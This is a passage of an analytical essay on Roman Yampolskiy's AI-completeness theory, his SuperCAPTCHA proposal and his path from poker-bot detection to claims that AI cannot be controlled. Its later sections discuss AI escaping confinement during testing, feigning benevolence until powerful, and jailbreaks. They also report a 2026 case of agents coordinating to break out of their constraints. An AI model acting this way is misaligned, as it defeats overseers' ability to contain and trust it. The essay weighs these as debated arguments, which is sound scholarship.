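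Turing anticipated such replies. In the sample dialogue in his 1950 paper, the respondent, asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, declines and claims never to have been able to write poetry.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, come close to making this objection. They note that a machine with superhuman arithmetic would pass by giving a wrong answer or saying that it could not do the sum. They also describe Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced 33% of its judges while posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, which excused its mistakes and ignorance. Yet they define AI problems by "the union of all humans" and repeat that the Turing test is AI-complete. The proof fails if a machine can pass while withholding an answer that only a few people can give, though not if it withholds one that no one can give, because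 such a question isn't an AI problem.

One way to repair the proof is to change the test so that a machine passes only if it answers every question as well as the best human specialist would. The reduction then works, but no individual person could pass, and the judges would need specialists to mark the answers. The theorem also becomes nearly empty, since the test just asks a machine to do whatever the Human Oracle can do. That alone doesn't make AI-completeness useless, because complexity theorists have a similarly artificial NP-complete problem, which asks whether a given checking program would accept any solution within a given number of steps. But NP-completeness became useful because people then found surprising reductions to problems that others already cared about, whereas Yampolskiy's reductions mostly rephrase a question or read it aloud.

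A milder change would require the machine to pass as a particular person. For the Sumerian passage, it would have to pass as an Assyriologist, who couldn't plausibly claim ignorance. This keeps more of Turing's idea, but it replaces one test with billions, and a machine could pass as most people but not as the specialist.

The other repair is to use HumanAverage. "No idea" then becomes the correct answer to the Sumerian question, and the proof no longer implies that the machine can translate it. But this limits AI problems to what ordinary people can do, which excludes specialist work. It also doesn't close the gap completely. A machine can make an ordinary person's slip in a sum and still pass. And when a crowd guesses the number of beans in a jar, the average is often better than almost any single guess, so a machine that imitates one person might not give the crowd's answer. One would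 have to allow for errors, as von Ahn and colleagues did with their probabilities. Yampolskiy seems to have had the ordinary person in mind at least sometimes, since his programming assignment requires the reply of "an average human".

### When the reduction does all the work

Another difficulty is that polynomial time describes how work grows as inputs get longer without limit, but people can read only so much in a lifetime. Beyond some length, the Human Oracle has nothing to return. That leaves a finite list of inputs and outputs, which a program with a big enough lookup table could handle in polynomial time. Nobody could build the table, but the definition requires only that an algorithm exist. The "reduction" from one AI problem to another could then solve the first problem by itself and ignore the second, so the definition, taken literally, would make adding two numbers AI-complete.

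Aaronson describes the same difficulty for problems in P, the class that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. If polynomial-time reductions are allowed, every problem in P is trivially "P-complete". The solution is to allow only reductions too weak to solve the problems themselves. Yampolskiy's own reductions would probably meet this requirement, because copying a question or reading it aloud takes very little computing. But he didn't impose it, and his diagram of the classes allows for AI problems and AI-complete problems to be the same set. He excluded chess because a board can hold only a limited amount of information, but the same is true of human beings. Von Ahn and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using fixed time limits and making no claims about unlimited inputs.

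### Criticism and later use

There appears to be little published criticism of the proof. Šekrst restates it without mentioning the gap, though she says that AI-complete problems still lack a complete mathematical formalization and at one point calls the Turing test result a conjecture. Her main reservation is that a machine might solve an AI-complete problem without understanding it. She draws on John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which someone produces fluent Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. Her reservation doesn't affect the proof, which is only about inputs and outputs.

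*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) makes a related criticism of other work, an attempted proof that learning humanlike behavior from data is intractable. It relied on an informal description of how people behave in various situations, but one cannot prove a reduction to a problem that has no rigorous definition. The Human Oracle has this weakness too. A "union of all human minds" needs a rule for choosing among them when they disagree, and Yampolskiy gave none for HumanBest.

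The University of Louisville's repository lists 47 citations for the 2013 chapter, and Yampolskiy reused the theory as the opening chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016). Most people still use "AI-complete" loosely. For example, Groppe and Jain, in *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems* (2024), apply it to anything that needs AGI for human-level performance, such as machine translation, and don't mention oracles or reductions.

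Other researchers have separately developed the idea of combining people with oracle machines. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use different kinds of reduction to distinguish between people who only monitor an AI system, those who make a single decision at the end, and those who work with it throughout. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation*, reverses the roles, so that an ordinary program consults an AI whose answers are partly random.

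### Proving that you have built an AI

Yampolskiy applied the theory to security in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012), which imagines a lone inventor who has built a human-level AI. Announcing it might attract thieves, spies and governments, but an inventor who keeps quiet gets no credit. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they know a proof without revealing anything about it. Yampolskiy wanted a similar way for the inventor to prove that the AI exists without revealing the machine itself.

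Yampolskiy proposed the "SuperCAPTCHA", a huge number of instances of an AI-complete problem with a short deadline. An ordinary CAPTCHA can't rule out a hired human helper, as Yan had argued, but a SuperCAPTCHA requires more work than people could do in the time allowed. Even seven billion people working together couldn't finish a test that needs 50 billion hours of human effort in one hour. Human graders then compare randomly chosen answers with what a person would have produced, and each good answer adds to the public's confidence.

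Another of his examples is labeling and describing 100 billion images in two minutes. Seven billion people sharing the work would each have about 8.4 seconds per image, which is long enough for a one-word label but too short for a detailed description.

The scheme deals well with human helpers, but it shows that a machine has human-level intelligence only if the chosen problem requires it, which the theory of AI-completeness has to establish. Current AI models can describe images in bulk, so passing the image-description version today would mainly prove access to a lot of computing power. The scheme is also not zero-knowledge in the strict sense, because developers can train one model on the outputs of another, and 100 billion good answers would give a rival plenty of training data.

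Yampolskiy's list of possible tests also includes writing a program that simulates human-level intelligence, which he notes is "currently too hard for people". By his definition, a problem that people can't solve is not an AI problem and so can't be AI-complete.

### What machines have done since

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that a program had passed a version of Turing's three-person test. Judges chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was prompted to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona.

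This fits the objection to the proof, since the persona made the model much more convincing but no more capable. If passing this test were AI-complete in the HumanBest sense, GPT-4.5 should also have been able to do everything the best human specialists could, and it couldn't. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that his theorem is about the test "in its general form", as Trazzi and Yampolskiy put it, with no limit on the questions. Five minutes of chat is a much weaker test, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. It does show that passing the kind of Turing test people actually run isn't enough to infer human-level ability across the board.

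Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that no software could program outside strictly restricted domains. That is no longer true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR has found that the length models can handle is growing rapidly.

Those models haven't solved "programming" as he defined it, which would mean meeting every requirement of every assignment. METR's headline figures are for tasks that a model completes only half the time. A label such as AI-hard concerns guaranteed success on all instances, so it is a poor guide to when machines will become useful. Šekrst makes the same point about NP-complete problems, for which people and computers often find good solutions but not the best one. Yampolskiy's example of an assignment beyond human ability is also out of date, because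 people have now written a program that passes at least a five-minute Turing test. What counts as an AI problem can therefore change as people learn to do more.

The intuition behind the slang has held up better than the formal definitions. Language did turn out to be hard to separate from other abilities, and the systems that mastered it can also write software and describe pictures. *AI-completeness* (Chow, 2007), the message that prompted Shipman's remark about Go, suggested a definition that fits this history more closely. It calls a problem AI-complete if the *methods* used to build a solver for it would also produce solvers for any other problem that needs intelligence, even if the first solver can't be used for the others directly. A Go program can't hold a conversation, but the neural networks and trial-and-error training behind the best Go programs have proved useful well beyond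 board games. However, "methods" is a vague word, so Chow's definition lacks the exactness that Yampolskiy wanted.

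## From bot detection to AI risk: what carried over

Yampolskiy was still publishing on bots, avatars and AI-completeness when he began writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every field. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, he says he became a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2010. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, worked on preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. In October 2011 he presented two papers on the subject at a conference in Thessaloniki. The old and new work overlapped:

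| Year | Bots, artimetrics and AI-completeness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Special issue on robot authentication | MIRI fellowship |
| 2011 | Chatbot authorship, avatar faces, first paper on the chess CAPTCHA | The two Thessaloniki papers |
| 2012 | *Artimetrics* article, chatbot drift, AI-completeness | Confinement of AI, work with Joshua Fox, advisory role at MIRI |

In the AI-completeness paper of April 2012, Yampolskiy cites both Thessaloniki papers and calls the arrival of superintelligence "certainly likely to happen".

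The Thessaloniki papers have little to do with bots. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy rejected machine ethics, the attempt to have machines make moral decisions. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe, even while repeatedly improving themselves. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) reviewed other people's ideas for handling a superintelligent machine that lacks common sense. If told to make everyone happy, such a machine might kill everyone, since no unhappy people would be left, or surgically fix a smile on every face.

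Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, helped Yampolskiy expand the machine ethics paper. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, in press by 2012, argues that rules are useless against an AI clever enough to get around them. It proposes that designers instead give the AI goals that reflect the full range of human values, and make sure it keeps those goals as it improves itself. In 2012, Yampolskiy also published a paper that treated confining a superintelligent AI as a computer security problem.

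### How he explains the change

Yampolskiy said on the interview show Triggernometry (2026) that poker bots were just appearing during his doctorate. The worry then was that they would collude against players or steal computing resources. As the bots improved, he said, "our ability to detect them, to prevent them was not always keeping up". He extended that trend to human-level AI and beyond, and saw no safety left.

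On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed in Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, Yampolskiy says he noticed that the bots kept getting better at poker and realized that, if this went on, machines would surpass people at everything. His account on *Triggernometry* is instead about defenders falling behind. The two accounts are compatible, but the *Triggernometry* claim is more specific and harder to confirm. His early papers describe bots evading the casinos' checks, but they don't measure whether detection was getting worse over time. In 2007, he and Govindaraju reported that recognizing bots by their play was feasible.

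The evidence for the extrapolation is better. The 2008 paper on the card test ends with a prediction that machines will one day be indistinguishable from people. The only consequence it describes is that the test would stop working, and it doesn't mention a threat to humanity.

By Yampolskiy's own account, his work on bots led him to the problem of controlling AI, but he concluded that control was impossible only years later, through other work. He told *The Diary of a CEO* that for at least his first five years in the field he was convinced that safe AI was achievable. In September 2026 he told Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, that it had taken him "almost a decade" to give up on controlling "god-like super machines". He said he changed his mind after examining the tools that control would require and finding each of them impossible.

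### Who coined "AI safety"?

Yampolskiy also said on *The Diary of a CEO* that he coined the term "AI safety", though he credited others with starting the field. His university repeats the claim, and Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) traces the term to the 2011 machine ethics paper.

Other people used the phrase earlier. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the Singularity Institute's guidelines on a mailing list, writing that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values". Schoon (2003) quoted the passage in a reply on May 14, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, and Hibbard (2003) answered two days later under the same title. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Singularity Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010),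 also uses the phrase "AI safety technologies". This is weaker evidence because the available copy cites a web page accessed in 2012, so someone may have revised the wording after 2010.

Yampolskiy has a better claim to "AI safety engineering" as the name of a proposed field, though he and Fox cite work on the subject going back to 1998. A founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety* that people worried about human extinction adopted the shorter term, "AI safety", around 2015. The director thinks they wanted a broader and more respectable label that also covered problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

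### Ideas found in both periods

Much of the early work assumes an opponent who adapts, whether a programmer disguising a bot or a program imitating a chosen player. Yampolskiy and Fox raise a similar problem about superintelligence. They write that an AI could show people its source code to prove that it means well, but if it gets better at deceiving people than at giving them proof they can check, its apparent goodwill "would do more harm than good". In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that defenders have an infinite surface to protect while attackers "only need to find one exploit".

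A poker bot, however, got past a new check because a person rewrote it, while a superintelligent AI would adapt on its own, in pursuit of its own goals. Nothing in the poker research suggested this, but writers at the Singularity Institute had already described it. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

Yampolskiy's belief that defenses eventually fail carried over more directly. In the AI-completeness paper, he considered a reversed CAPTCHA that would test for abilities people lack without calculators and reject anyone who did too well. He expected this test would also be easy to beat once someone had compiled a list of human limits and biases for a machine to copy. He now makes a similar argument about isolating an advanced AI from the outside world. He said on The Great Simplification that such measures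 make AI "safer, not safe" and gain time. He added that they may not gain much, because a sufficiently capable system could escape during testing, before its developers have decided whether to release it.

Yampolskiy also remained interested in proof. In his work on AI-completeness, he tried to prove which problems need human-level intelligence, and in 2011 he wanted AI systems to come with proofs of safety. He now collects reasons why nobody can provide such proofs. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) describes a journal article of his with 50 "impossibility results" and his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

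Yampolskiy argues that developers testing a system that does new physics can't list its possible mistakes, because they don't know what it will come up with. In his example of a program that books flights, they can check for the obvious mistakes, such as a departure later than the date the traveler needs to arrive.

This is a good reason to distrust testing, but it doesn't establish that control is impossible. Yampolskiy often compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would violate well-tested laws of nature, but there is no comparable law about controlling AI. The closest result in computer science is probably Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves safely. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program, designed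 with the proof in mind, is safe. Yampolskiy could reply that today's AI models aren't designed that way, since developers train them on data and then study what they have learned. That is a strong objection to relying on current methods, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

### Breaches that nobody can repair

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) contains Yampolskiy's most explicit comparison of AI safety with his old field. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.) The paper collects reported failures of AI systems and predicts that they will become steadily more frequent and more serious. It treats failures of narrow AI, which does one kind of task, as about as serious as ordinary security failures, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might be a catastrophe from which people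 cannot recover. AI safety therefore has to aim for zero successful attacks, whereas cybersecurity aims to reduce their number. The paper calls the zero-failure standard "unachievable" because every security system eventually fails.

Yampolskiy repeated the argument in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018). *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) sums up the resulting definition of AI safety as "an extreme subset of cybersecurity".

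The poker system is an example of the ordinary kind of security. It let some impostors in, but a casino might still have found it useful because it can refund robbed customers. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the victim of a hack gets a new password and a new credit card and moves on.

But safety measures can fail often without failing catastrophically, so the argument has to show more than that some failure is certain. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do. This suggests that the worst failure of a superintelligent system would be terrible, but it doesn't show how many smaller failures people would see first or whether they could learn from them.

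### The 99.9% estimate

The figure most often associated with Yampolskiy is a 99.9% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within the next hundred years. His Wikipedia article attributes it to his 2024 conversation with Fridman. Fridman introduced him as someone who put the risk at "99.99 and many more nines", and proposed the hundred years after Yampolskiy asked what time frame the question covered. Yampolskiy immediately replied with the comparison to perpetual motion.

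When Hagens asked in September 2026 whether he had changed his 99% odds of extinction, Yampolskiy said the figure "just represents the impossibility" of building a controlled superintelligence, and that the individual nines don't correspond to anything. The figure also applies only if someone builds superintelligence, which he thinks people can and should refuse to do.

The estimate depends on whether the yearly risk falls over time. If the chance of extinction is p every year, the chance of surviving a century is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 0.1% when p is about 6.7%. A fairly modest yearly risk therefore makes extinction nearly certain if it never falls. If the risk starts at 6.7% but shrinks by a tenth each year as people improve their defenses, the total over the century is only about 49%. Yampolskiy expects the risk to grow because AI keeps getting more capable. Someone who expects defenses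 to improve faster than the threats can agree that every safeguard is fallible and still arrive at a much lower estimate.

The step from losing control to extinction also needs its own argument. Yampolskiy told Fridman that people might instead survive without being in charge, "like animals in a zoo". He considers that outcome terrible too, but the 99.9% estimate doesn't refer to it.

In October 2025, Yampolskiy's university reported that he wanted developers to pause work on superintelligence until they could assure its safety, if they ever could. By September 2026, he was saying on the podcast The Great Simplification that a pause was not enough and that its development had to be banned permanently. He still favors narrow AI for specific problems, such as predicting how proteins fold.

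### Is AI risk a security problem?

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, thinks the comparison with security is misleading. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to Yudkowsky, but its argument also applies to Yampolskiy. People with a "security mindset" assume that an intelligent opponent will find any flaw they leave. Pope argues that computer security is hard largely because such opponents exist, whereas an AI in training does not automatically look for ways to defeat its trainers, and whether it becomes an opponent depends on how the training goes. He also thinks intuitions from ordinary software transfer poorly, since a small change can break a conventional program while neural networks often tolerate considerable damage.

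AI models already have human opponents, who try to "jailbreak" them, meaning trick them into doing something their developers didn't intend. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he doubted there was a single large language model that nobody had managed to jailbreak. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope argued that a jailbroken model is typically obeying its user against the developer's wishes, which is misuse rather than an AI escaping human control. They also noted that developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Yampolskiy thinks this access is of little use while people understand so few of the numbers.

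A 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has strengthened Yampolskiy's side of this exchange. When Hagens asked him about it, Yampolskiy said that thousands of agents had worked together for four months to get around their constraints and break out of confinement. If he is right, an AI can behave like an intruder without a human directing it, which Pope thought developers did not need to assume. People eventually discovered the breach and survived it, so it is not an example of the unrecoverable failure Yampolskiy fears. He was more troubled by how long it had gone unnoticed.

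Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that safeguards fail but reach a different conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. A language model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more of the defense in email filters, banks and other places where the harm would occur. They worry that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile by creating single points of failure. They also doubt that greater intelligence alone would let an AI overwhelm everyone else.

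Yampolskiy agrees that defenders can keep up "for a while", but he thinks they will eventually lose because the gap in ability will grow too large. He also thinks that resilience can't help if a failure leaves no one to recover. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, this assumes the disputed claim that one AI could get so far ahead of people and their own AI tools.

Experience with security can't settle this disagreement. As Yampolskiy told Hagens, people have always been able to restrain one another because they are roughly equal in intelligence and power. Until recently, every attacker that security researchers studied, including the programmers of poker bots, was within that range. If superintelligence would be as different as he believes, the casinos' experience is weak evidence about what it would do. Resilience seems the better policy for AI whose failures people can survive, which is most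 of what security teams deal with now. It doesn't solve Yampolskiy's worst case, though he has not shown that this case is nearly certain.

### How much his background explains

Yampolskiy gave the interviews in which he connects poker bots to superintelligence well over a decade after his doctorate. People tend to describe their careers as a single story, and interviewers ask them to. His publications support part of his account, and the strongest evidence is his 2008 prediction, which he made before any of his safety papers.

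But he also drew on other people's arguments. His paper on the singularity paradox discusses Yudkowsky, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Steve Omohundro, who had argued that intelligent machines would seek resources and protect themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox take the idea of an "intelligence explosion" from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965, before online bots existed.

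Most of these people did not come from computer security, so one did not need a security background to reach conclusions like Yampolskiy's. His own security background probably did influence what he contributed, though. Yudkowsky and colleagues had listed computer security among the tools researchers might use to model the risks of AI, and Yampolskiy was well placed to take that up, as he did in his work on confinement and later in the 2016 comparison.

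Nor was such a background enough to make someone warn about superintelligence. Govindaraju co-wrote the papers on poker bots but has not become known for such warnings. Narayanan became known in computer security for identifying people in supposedly anonymous data, and later worked on recognizing anonymous authors by their writing style. His work was very close to Yampolskiy's early research, but he went on to argue for resilience.
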